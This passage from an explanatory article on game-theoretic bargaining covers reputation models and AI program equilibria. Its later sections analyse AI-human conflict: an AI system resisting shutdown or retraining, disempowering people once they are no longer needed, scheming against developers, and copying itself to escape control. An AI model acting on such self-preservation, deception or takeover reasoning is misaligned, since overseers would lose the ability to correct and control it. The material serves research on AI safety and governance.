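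This also gives A a reason to carry out a threat that lowers its own payoff. If A has announced a position that includes harming B, failing to harm B in even one round would show that A is normal. A later paper, *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015), argues that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in the repeated game than in Nash's original one.

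### Why moderate demands win

Suppose A demands 4.5 of the 6 points and harms B while waiting, as in Nash's solution. B demands an equal split and defects while waiting. Until one of them gives in, A gets 0 a round and B gets −3.

Neither player gives in at a predictable time, because the other would then simply wait for it. Instead, each gives in at a random time, at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and accepting. B loses 4.5 points a round by waiting, the difference between −3 and the 1.5 on offer. If A gives in, B gets 3 instead of 1.5 in every later round. If r is the interest rate at which both discount the future, A must give in at the rate

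r × 4.5/1.5 = 3r.

A loses only 3 points a round by waiting, since it gets 0 instead of the 3 on offer, and also gains 1.5 points a round if B gives in. B therefore gives in at a rate of r × 3/1.5 = 2r. At δ = 0.9, r is about 0.105, so A gives in at a rate of about 0.32 per round and B at about 0.21.

Giving in faster gives A the advantage, because if a normal A would probably have given in by now, holding out is strong evidence that A is stubborn. If each player starts with a 1% chance of being stubborn, A's reputation would reach certainty after about 15 rounds, and B's only after about 22. In equilibrium they have to reach certainty together, since a normal player who became sure of facing a stubborn opponent would give in immediately. B can make up the difference only by giving in at the start with a probability of about 78%. If B doesn't give in then, the chance that B is stubborn rises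 to 4.6%, and both reputations reach certainty in the fifteenth round.

| Initial chance that each player is stubborn | Chance that B gives in at once | Average payoff of a normal A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 78% | 4.18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 4.43 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 4.49 |

The advantage grows as truly stubborn players become rarer. Reputations for stubbornness then start lower and take longer to build, so the difference in their growth rates has a larger effect.

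A cannot get more than 4.5 by demanding more. If A demands 5.5 and B insists on Nash's share of 1.5, A gives in at a rate of 3.5r and B at 4.5r, so B has the advantage. More generally, while A harms and B defects, A has the advantage if A's demand exceeds B's by less than 3 points. The only demands that add up to the total and differ by exactly 3 are 4.5 and 1.5. If A only defected while waiting, the critical difference would be 0 and the same reasoning would give 3 each. A therefore chooses the action and demand that Nash recommends, and Abreu and Pearce prove that this holds in general. As stubbornness becomes very rare for both players, every equilibrium gives them close to Nash's payoffs, provided that each might be the stubborn type who follows Nash's recommendation.

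The result also holds when stubborn players follow complicated rules, such as raising their demands over time or punishing the other for a generous offer. The players do not have to be very patient, because a higher interest rate makes both give in faster by the same proportion, but they do have to be equally patient. Fanning and Wolitzky explain that when two players divide a fixed sum with no other payoffs, the more patient one gets the larger share because that player loses less by waiting.

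The argument depends on contracts, because without them a player who gives in has no guarantee of receiving what the other offered. Without contracts, once both players have revealed themselves as normal, they are back in an ordinary repeated game with all its equilibria, and Abreu and Pearce note that folk theorems then still hold even if players may be stubborn. Their result therefore does not predict play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the earlier sections, where nobody enforces agreements. It resembles the standoff with an extortioner, where giving in makes sense only if the victim believes that the demand is fixed.

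### Stubborn players who may be soft

In Abreu and Pearce's model, a stubborn player's announcement is always true, so a player who hears one needs to consider only whether the other is normal or stubborn in exactly the way announced. Wolitzky's *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (2011) drops this assumption. Some stubborn players in his model are soft, meaning that they behave like tough ones at first but may later accept a bad offer.

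Wolitzky's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither player has a harmful action, and it converts easily to the standard payoffs with side payments. A tough player always defects and insists on 3 of the 6 points. If every stubborn player is tough, each normal player gets exactly 3, however small the chance that a player is stubborn. Now suppose nine out of ten stubborn players are soft. Normal players can prove at the start that they are normal, and in Wolitzky's equilibrium they do.

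If A fails to do so, B concludes that A is stubborn but probably soft. B demands 5 points, which leaves A with 1, and waits. Soft players give in at a rate that makes waiting worth as much to B as accepting 3 immediately. At δ = 0.9, it takes about 22 rounds for B to become certain that A is tough and accept A's terms. A earns 1 point a round until then, and the later payments of 3 raise A's average only to 1.2. Any agreement that gives A more than 1.2 is better than imitating a stubborn player, so A reveals that it is normal and takes what the equilibrium offers.

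The range of possible divisions depends on how many stubborn players are tough.

| Share of stubborn players who are tough | Payoffs each normal player can get in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| All | 3 |
| 80% | Anything between 2.6 and 3.4 |
| 50% | Anything between 2 and 4 |
| 10% | Anything between 1.2 and 4.8 |

Wolitzky extends the construction to any finite stage game with two players whose interests conflict. Starting from any beliefs about stubborn players, he adds enough soft types to make almost every efficient division above the minmax payoffs an equilibrium. He can do this without changing the total chance that a player is stubborn. To predict the division, one therefore has to know how common a stubborn type is compared with others that look like it, not only that it is possible.

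Wolitzky notes that a few soft players do not overturn Abreu and Pearce's result. In the table, if one stubborn player in five is soft, the split can differ only modestly from an equal one. The result remains a good guide when each bargainer can see from the start what the other is committed to, but not when most people who talk tough eventually back down. A negotiator's commitment is visible, for example, if they have published instructions that only a slow vote can change. Wolitzky's objection also depends on the players being about equally patient. A much more patient player can hold out until the other's doubts are gone and then get nearly everything.

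A player who can leave the relationship is also harder to intimidate. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 8*, slides for an economics course at Northwestern University, explains a result that Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel published in 2002. Suppose two equally patient players are dividing 6 points and would normally agree on 3 each. A stubborn player demands 4, but either player can end the talks, after which each gets 2.5. A normal player would rather leave than accept the remaining 2. Someone who imitates a stubborn player therefore gets 2.5 instead of 3, so normal players don't do it. This example has only one stubborn type on each side. A type that demanded 3.2 would leave the other player with 2.8, which is better than leaving. The option to leave may therefore limit what a stubborn player can extract without removing the advantage.

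### When threats are carried out

If stubbornness is rare and the players choose moderate positions, they agree almost at once and lose almost nothing to the threats. They lose much more if both imitate greedy types. Suppose A demands 5.5 points and harms B while waiting, and B demands 2.5 and defects while waiting. Each then loses 3.5 points a round by waiting instead of giving in, and gains 2 a round if the other gives in, so neither has an advantage. If their initial reputations are also equal, neither gives in at the start. Each is always indifferent between waiting and accepting the other's terms, so their expected payoffs equal what the other has offered, 3.5 for A and 0.5 for B. On average the standoff destroys 2 of the 6 points. If both really are stubborn, it never ends, and A gets 0 and B gets −3 in every round.

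Players can also end up in a standoff by misjudging each other. In the earlier example, where A demands 4.5 and B demands 3, A expects B to give in immediately because both have a 1% chance of being stubborn. But suppose B mistakenly thinks A's chance is one in a million. B calculates that A would need about 44 rounds to build a reputation, twice as long as B would, so B expects A to give in immediately. Both wait for the other to give in, and A starts harming B.

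Evidence from labour disputes fits part of this account. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise studies of union contracts, which found that strikes were more common and lasted longer when there was more uncertainty about the two sides' private information. But the studies also found more compromises than these models predict, and one side rarely gave in completely. Real negotiators can evidently compromise in ways that a contest between two fixed demands leaves out.

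The ability to harm reduces the players' combined expected payoff even more if both have it. Suppose B can also give up 1 point to take 4 from A. If both threaten harm, the threat point is (−4, −4), so Nash's theory again gives them 3 each. The threats cancel out in the division, but if the players fail to agree, they now get −8 between them instead of 2. Suppose bargaining fails one time in ten, whatever threats the players can make. Their expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

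| | B cannot harm | B can harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A cannot harm** | 2.8, 2.8 | 1.05, 4.05 |
| **A can harm** | 4.05, 1.05 | 2.3, 2.3 |

Each player does better if they can harm the other, whether or not the other can harm them, but both do worse when both can do harm than when neither can. Deciding whether to acquire a harmful threat is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

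## Models of bargaining between AI systems and with people

A developer can copy a program, read its code, or run it privately to see what it will do, none of which is possible with a person. Theorists have used these possibilities to model bargaining between AI systems, and legal scholars and safety researchers have modelled bargaining between AI systems and people. Most of this work shows what would follow if AI systems had stable goals and pursued them rationally. Current language models may not fit that description, because deadlines and prompts change their behaviour so much.

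### Repetition inside a single encounter

Two AI agents that will meet only once cannot reward or punish each other in future rounds. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a device that gives them an equivalent of those rounds by simulating their encounter and showing both agents the result before they choose.

A single simulation is not enough to sustain cooperation. If only the real agents see a simulation, an agent that sees one knows that it is itself real and that nobody will respond to its choice, so it defects.

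In the full version, each simulated pair first watches a simulation of its own. Before adding each level, the device has a small probability, such as 1%, of stopping there. The pair at the bottom chooses without having seen a simulation. The pair above sees their choices before making its own, and so on up to the real pair, who see every level below them. Only the real pair's choices affect the payoffs, and the agents at every level care only about those payoffs.

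An agent that has watched seven simulations cannot tell whether it is real or is the eighth simulation. If the device adds each level with probability p, the chance that the agent is real is 1 − p, however many simulations it has seen. Suppose both agents use grim trigger, cooperating unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. An agent that defects earns 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so the real agent earns 1. This is the earlier grim-trigger calculation with p in place of δ, so cooperation is an equilibrium if p ≥ 1/2.

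Kovarik and colleagues prove that the simulation game is equivalent to the repeated game for any stage game and any number of players. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real encounter to the last. The folk theorems therefore apply to the simulation game too, and they allow unequal outcomes there. With a 1% chance of refusal, for example, one agent might exploit the other whenever the number of simulations they have seen is zero or a multiple of ten, while both cooperate the rest of the time. The exploitation happens in about 10.5% of encounters, and the exploiter averages 3.21 while the other agent averages 2.69.

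Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use such a device only if everyone gains, because each person must first hand the decision to an agent that the device can simulate. The need for consent would have protected Taylor's prisoners, who would refuse a device that took them from 30 degrees to 99. It offers little protection in the prisoner's dilemma, because both players get 1 without the device and more than 1 in every outcome that the folk theorem covers.

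The number of levels must also be uncertain. If the device can run at most three simulations, an agent that has seen three knows it is real, and backward induction leads to defection at every level.

Finally, the agents must be unable to tell a simulation from reality. In one of Kovarik and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each let a trusted third party donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each submits a program that receives only a list of earlier donations and returns a number. If the programs had to make the payments from Alice's and Bob's bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems for the simulation. The method therefore suits simple tasks with little outside contact better than negotiations over the open internet.

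### Programs that read or run each other

Players can also submit programs that read each other's code instead of using a shared device. Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such games in 2004. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, neither can gain by submitting a different one, even though they play only once. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that if two people write slightly different versions of this program, the programs will defect against each other.

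A less fragile program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, uses this fact to show that such a proof exists. However, a program may be unable to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

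Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies the result, so it needs no proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives the program in three lines. When two copies play each other, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain contains 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates, and every earlier run copies it.

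This is a version of tit for tat in which 1 − ε takes the place of δ. Suppose the other program cooperates with probability c, and the programs share no source of randomness. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, and with the standard payoffs the other player expects

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)c − (1 − ε)c².

Full cooperation, c = 1, maximises this payoff if ε ≤ 1/3. This is equivalent to 1 − ε ≥ 2/3, tit for tat's threshold. At ε = 0.4, a program that defects one time in six earns 3.02, slightly more than the 3 from always cooperating.

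With three players, if each program simulates both of the others, every run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, and for ε below 1/2 the runs can multiply without end. Simulating only one player, chosen at random, avoids this, but if player 1 then sees player 2 defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 started it or was punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many imagined rounds have passed. The programs can then examine the whole imagined history, and a full folk theorem holds. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared randomness, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's equilibria.

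These results assume that the program a player displays is the one that will play. If a player can replace the program after the other has read it, the players are back in the one-shot game, where both defect.

### The race to commit first

A player who can display a binding program can also make the binding threats that Nash's theory of bargaining requires. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this ability could lead to disaster. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore, for example, whether someone maliciously created their situation. Once another player has irrevocably committed to a demand, such an agent gives in if it expects refusing to be worse. Each agent therefore wants to commit first. It may even prefer not to find out what the other has done, because knowing could lead it to give in.

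Suppose two agents are dividing 6 points, and each can either stay flexible or commit to demanding 4.5. If both commit, they fail to agree and get 1 each.

| | Other stays flexible | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 4.5 |
| **Commit** | 4.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

An agent gains by committing if the other agent commits with probability below 3/4. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each commits with probability 3/4, so both commit in 56% of encounters. They average 1.875 points each, although they could have had 3.

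The game in the table is chicken. Kokotajlo worries that AI systems might commit very early, before thinking about whom they will face. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, though he later added that they had stood the test of time.

More capable systems might see the danger and avoid it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence, originally recommended that an agent not simulate the other until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating. Two agents that follow the original advice can also still make incompatible demands, because each commits without simulating the other.

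A compulsory delay before commitments become binding would let agents withdraw incompatible demands. But each agent might then try to decide last, and someone would have to enforce the delay.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that renegotiate. If their original instructions would lead to a wasteful outcome, they replace that outcome with one that is better for both players. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the players act that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who delegate their choices to agents. The idea suits games with many equilibria, because the players don't have to agree on which equilibrium they would otherwise have reached.

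The guarantee holds for a given pair of original instructions, but players may give different instructions if they expect renegotiation. Suppose that renegotiation raises the payoff from a collision in the table from 1 to 1.2. Committing is now less risky, so each agent commits with probability 5/6. The average payoff falls from 1.875 to 1.75 because the agents collide more often, even though they lose less in each collision. Renegotiating to 3 each would avoid this loss, but the players would have to accept an equal split in advance.

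### Redirecting a threat

Another proposal leaves the bargaining unchanged and is meant to make failure less harmful. In 2017 Tobias Baumann suggested giving an AI agent a surrogate goal, which makes the agent care as much about preventing something harmless as about preventing a real loss. An opponent can then threaten the harmless thing instead. According to *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements.

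In an example from the previous section, A can give up 1 point to take 4 points from B, and bargaining fails one time in ten. A then expects 4.05 points and B expects 1.05. Suppose B delegates the bargaining to an agent that cares as much about A deleting a worthless file as about losing 4 points. A threatens to delete the file, and the agent concedes as much as before. If bargaining fails, A deletes the file and B gets 1 point instead of −3. B's expected payoff rises to 1.45, and A's stays at 4.05 provided A also loses 1 point by deleting the file.

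If A could delete the file without losing any points, threatening to do so would get A 5 of the 6 points under Nash's formula. B would then expect only 1 point, less than without the surrogate goal. If A lost more than 1 point by deleting the file, A would go back to the original threat.

A must also believe that the agent will make concessions to protect the file. This is hard to establish because B has an incentive to tell the agent to stop conceding over a worthless file. *Implementing surrogate goals* therefore requires the goal to be credible. The paper points out that, unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other player, and B can adopt one without knowing who has the stronger bargaining position. But if the other player ignores the surrogate goal and the agent's response to ordinary threats has also changed, B may be worse off. The method also doesn't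 prevent the concession itself, so B still accepts 1.5 points instead of 3 when the threat succeeds.

### Shutdown as a prisoner's dilemma

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to people and AI systems whose goals conflict. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone, and the payoffs are the standard ones multiplied by 1,000. In this model, people attack an AI system if they shut it down, retrain it, or otherwise prevent it from pursuing its goals.

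| Symbol | For people | For the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| T | They disable the system and keep all the resources | It disempowers people and keeps all the resources |
| R | They live alongside the system or trade with it | It pursues its own goals or trades |
| P | They fight a costly conflict | It fights a costly conflict |
| S | They lose control without having attacked | People shut it down or retrain it without a fight |
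| δ | Patience, and the chance that dealings continue | The same, including the chance that nobody retires or retrains it |

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law gives people and AI systems an incentive to attack each other. A company owns its AI systems and can delete any that do not serve its purposes. The company benefits from replacing a system, but everyone bears the risk that the system will resist. Threatening the system with punishment does not help if it already expects people to shut it down, because in a repeated game shutdown deters bad behaviour only if good behaviour would prevent it.

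The payoffs depend on what the AI system is trying to achieve. If it cares only about its own future activity, retirement ends the game. If it wants some change in the world and its successor will pursue the same change, it loses little by being retired, while retraining could be as bad as deletion. Developers may not know which case they face. Storing a retired system instead of deleting it might raise S, but only if the system values the chance that someone will run it again.

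Salib and Goldstein chose a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to resolve of the likely games, and they acknowledge that other models would lead to different conclusions. They also assign payoffs as if all people were one player and all AI systems were another.

Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted could produce peace in this model, but only within narrow limits. People would still exploit the system but guarantee it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the system gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. People accept this because, even after giving up 1,500 of the 5,000 from a successful attack, they have more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the system alone. If a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer could satisfy both sides. The peace also depends on people continuing to exploit the system, because if they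 left it alone, its best response would be to attack.

### Trade as a repeated game

Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as trading computing power for a new vaccine. Each bargain gives each side 3 points, and either side can still attack at any time and end the trading. After 1,667 bargains, each side has earned 5,001 points, more than it could have gained by attacking first.

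This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is wrong if δ is too low. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 points each has a total value of 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. At δ = 0.999 the total is 3,000, so no number of exchanges is enough. Growth in the value of the exchanges could make up the difference. If each were worth 0.05% more than the last, the total at δ = 0.999 would be about 6,000.

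Even if trade is valuable enough, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since neither side wants to be the only one that holds back. If trade is worth V in total, a player should choose it only if the chance that the other will also trade is at least

1,000/(V − 4,000).

This chance must be 99.9% if V is 5,001, 50% if V is 6,000 and about 17% if V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to be worth far more than attack, in which case a moderate amount of trust would be enough. They also argue that granting rights would help create this trust by showing that people intend to cooperate. The experiments with people support their emphasis on trust, since cooperation in them depended on how much confidence it required.

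One objection is that law may not matter, because both sides might trade without legal rights if trade is valuable enough and might ignore the law if it isn't. Salib and Goldstein reply that judges, police and companies follow legal rules in most cases, and that legal change is too slow to leave until a crisis.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that it is hard to discuss deals with AI systems without treating them like people, because a deal requires someone who wants something. Salib and Goldstein's model requires only that a system respond to incentives and have fairly stable goals, not that it be conscious. If a system's goals change with its prompt, no single set of payoffs describes it, and a promise that would have influenced it under one prompt may have no effect under another.

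### When one side no longer needs the other

The model assumes that people and AI systems can keep trading without a known end. If both instead know the date when AI systems will no longer need people, that date acts as a known last round, and backward induction rules out all cooperation before it.

Uncertainty about when one side will stop needing the other lowers δ. Suppose people and an AI system would otherwise have δ = 0.95, but each round has a 1/2 chance of being the last before this happens. The effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, just below grim trigger's threshold of 1/2. Steady cooperation could be an equilibrium if this chance were about 47% or less, and risk-dominant if it were about 37% or less.

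These limits depend on how long a round lasts. In Salib and Goldstein's trading game, attacking wins 5,000 however small each exchange is. Ignoring other reasons for discounting, the two sides would have to expect at least 1,667 more exchanges before the balance of power changed. That would take over four and a half years at one exchange a day, but only 17 days at a hundred a day.

The weaker side's position after the change also matters. In the example with δ = 0.95, suppose people get nothing once the AI system no longer needs them. If they attack now, they earn 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, and the change never happens. They do better to attack if the chance of the change is above about 8% a round, far below the 47% from the simple calculation. The AI system also has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to do without people, so they can learn little from its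 good behaviour about what it will do later.

Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian's explanation of the war between Athens and Sparta. Salib and Goldstein argue that it undermines a bare right not to be deleted, but that trade can avoid it by creating new value for both sides. Their example of war shows how much value trade would have to create. War destroys 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects 40% from fighting. If the AI system's chance of winning will later rise to 90%, it could then expect 72% from fighting and would leave people at most 28% in any agreement. People who foresee this would rather fight now, when they can expect 40%.

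If trade had increased total resources by half in the meantime, 28% of the larger total would equal 42% of the original, and waiting would be slightly better. But people could expect only 8% from fighting at that stage, so the AI system would not have to offer 28%. They might have to accept little more than 8% of the larger total, or about 12% of the original resources. Trade therefore makes peace more attractive but doesn't prevent the stronger side from later demanding nearly everything.

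Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could increase the danger by helping a moderately powerful system become overwhelmingly powerful, but they argue that without rights such a system would attack soon anyway, so in the worst case rights delay the conflict. This argument depends on their initial assumption of a prisoner's dilemma. If people could have kept control of the system for longer, the delay might give it time and money to become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein respond that a system that could threaten people with a little more money is already hard to control, since it might persuade people to help it or copy itself to other computers.

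They also propose ways to keep the balance from shifting. AI systems would have no right to improve or reproduce themselves without oversight, and they would have to report how they use computing power. People could also develop ways to make an attack hurt the attacker, such as a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Even an imperfect off switch could help, because it only has to make an attack risky enough to be worth less than trade.

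People might also remain useful even if AI systems were better at every task. A system that can do extremely valuable work loses a lot by spending time on anything else, so it may pay people to do less valuable jobs. This argument from comparative advantage fails if people need a resource whose scarcity limits what the system can do, such as energy. The system might then gain more by taking the energy people use than by trading for their work.

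### Promises that an AI system cannot check

Other researchers propose making deals with AI systems before they become powerful. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considers systems that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of taking over. People might offer such a system something in return for revealing its aims and helping them control its successors.

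A weak AI system may accept a modest offer because it has few alternatives. If it has a 2% chance of taking over and values resources in proportion to their amount, it would need a promise of more than 2% of what it could gain by taking over. If it also thinks there is only a 20% chance that people will keep the promise, the offer has to exceed 10%. A system with a 50% chance of taking over and the same doubts would refuse even an offer of everything. *Making deals with early schemers* therefore treats credible commitment as a fundamental difficulty and predicts that people will have to offer more generous terms to make up for the doubt.

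Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains why an AI system might be so doubtful. People control much of what it remembers and sees, so they can fabricate evidence that they have kept a promise. This is an extreme case of the signalling problem in repeated games. If a broken promise produces the same records as a kept one, the system can't punish people for breaking it without punishing them just as often for keeping it. The threat of punishment then gives people no reason to keep the promise.

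*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers the problem more manageable than earlier proposals do. It recommends deals that people can complete soon, and that the AI system can verify they have completed, over those that rely on long-term promises. Small, quick exchanges leave each side less to gain by cheating, much as in Salib and Goldstein's trading game. They are less suitable if the system wants a share of the distant future. A trust could hold the payment so that the system would not have to rely on its developer, but the system would still have to rely on the trustees.

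*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, considers agreements that people or countries make before they know who will be stronger. The United States and China might agree to share future resources while each still fears that the other will dominate. Both could gain from this insurance, and so might people and an AI system that were unsure who would prevail. But once the uncertainty ends, the stronger side has a reason to break the agreement. In Forethought's scenario, the agreement's reliability therefore depends on outside enforcement and on AI tools that let the parties bind themselves.

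### Copies and uncertain identity

Repeated games also assume that each player can recognise the other. A developer can run many copies of an AI system, and a copy that has cheated might return under a new name. Suppose people use grim trigger but connect a defection to the right system only with probability i. When they fail to make the connection, cooperation continues. With the standard payoffs, defecting does not pay if

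i ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

People have to recognise the defector at least one time in nine when δ = 0.9, and at least two times in three when δ = 0.6. Identification therefore need not be perfect, but it must be more reliable when δ is lower and cooperation is already harder to sustain.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies of an AI system with identical goals may act as a single player if they can coordinate. This would simplify bargaining, because a promise by one copy could bind the others. It would also weaken punishments aimed at individual copies, since deleting one would hardly matter to the rest. If the copies developed different goals, people would have to find out which copies had accepted a deal. AI systems face a similar problem with people, because one company's promise does not bind its competitors or a later government.

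A system may also be unsure whether an offer is real. In Kovarik and colleagues' device, doubt about being in a simulation encourages cooperation, because a simulated choice affects what the real agents do. In ordinary testing, the same doubt can make a deal harder to reach. If a system believes that nine out of ten offers are tests that pay nothing, it will value a genuine offer at a tenth of its stated amount.
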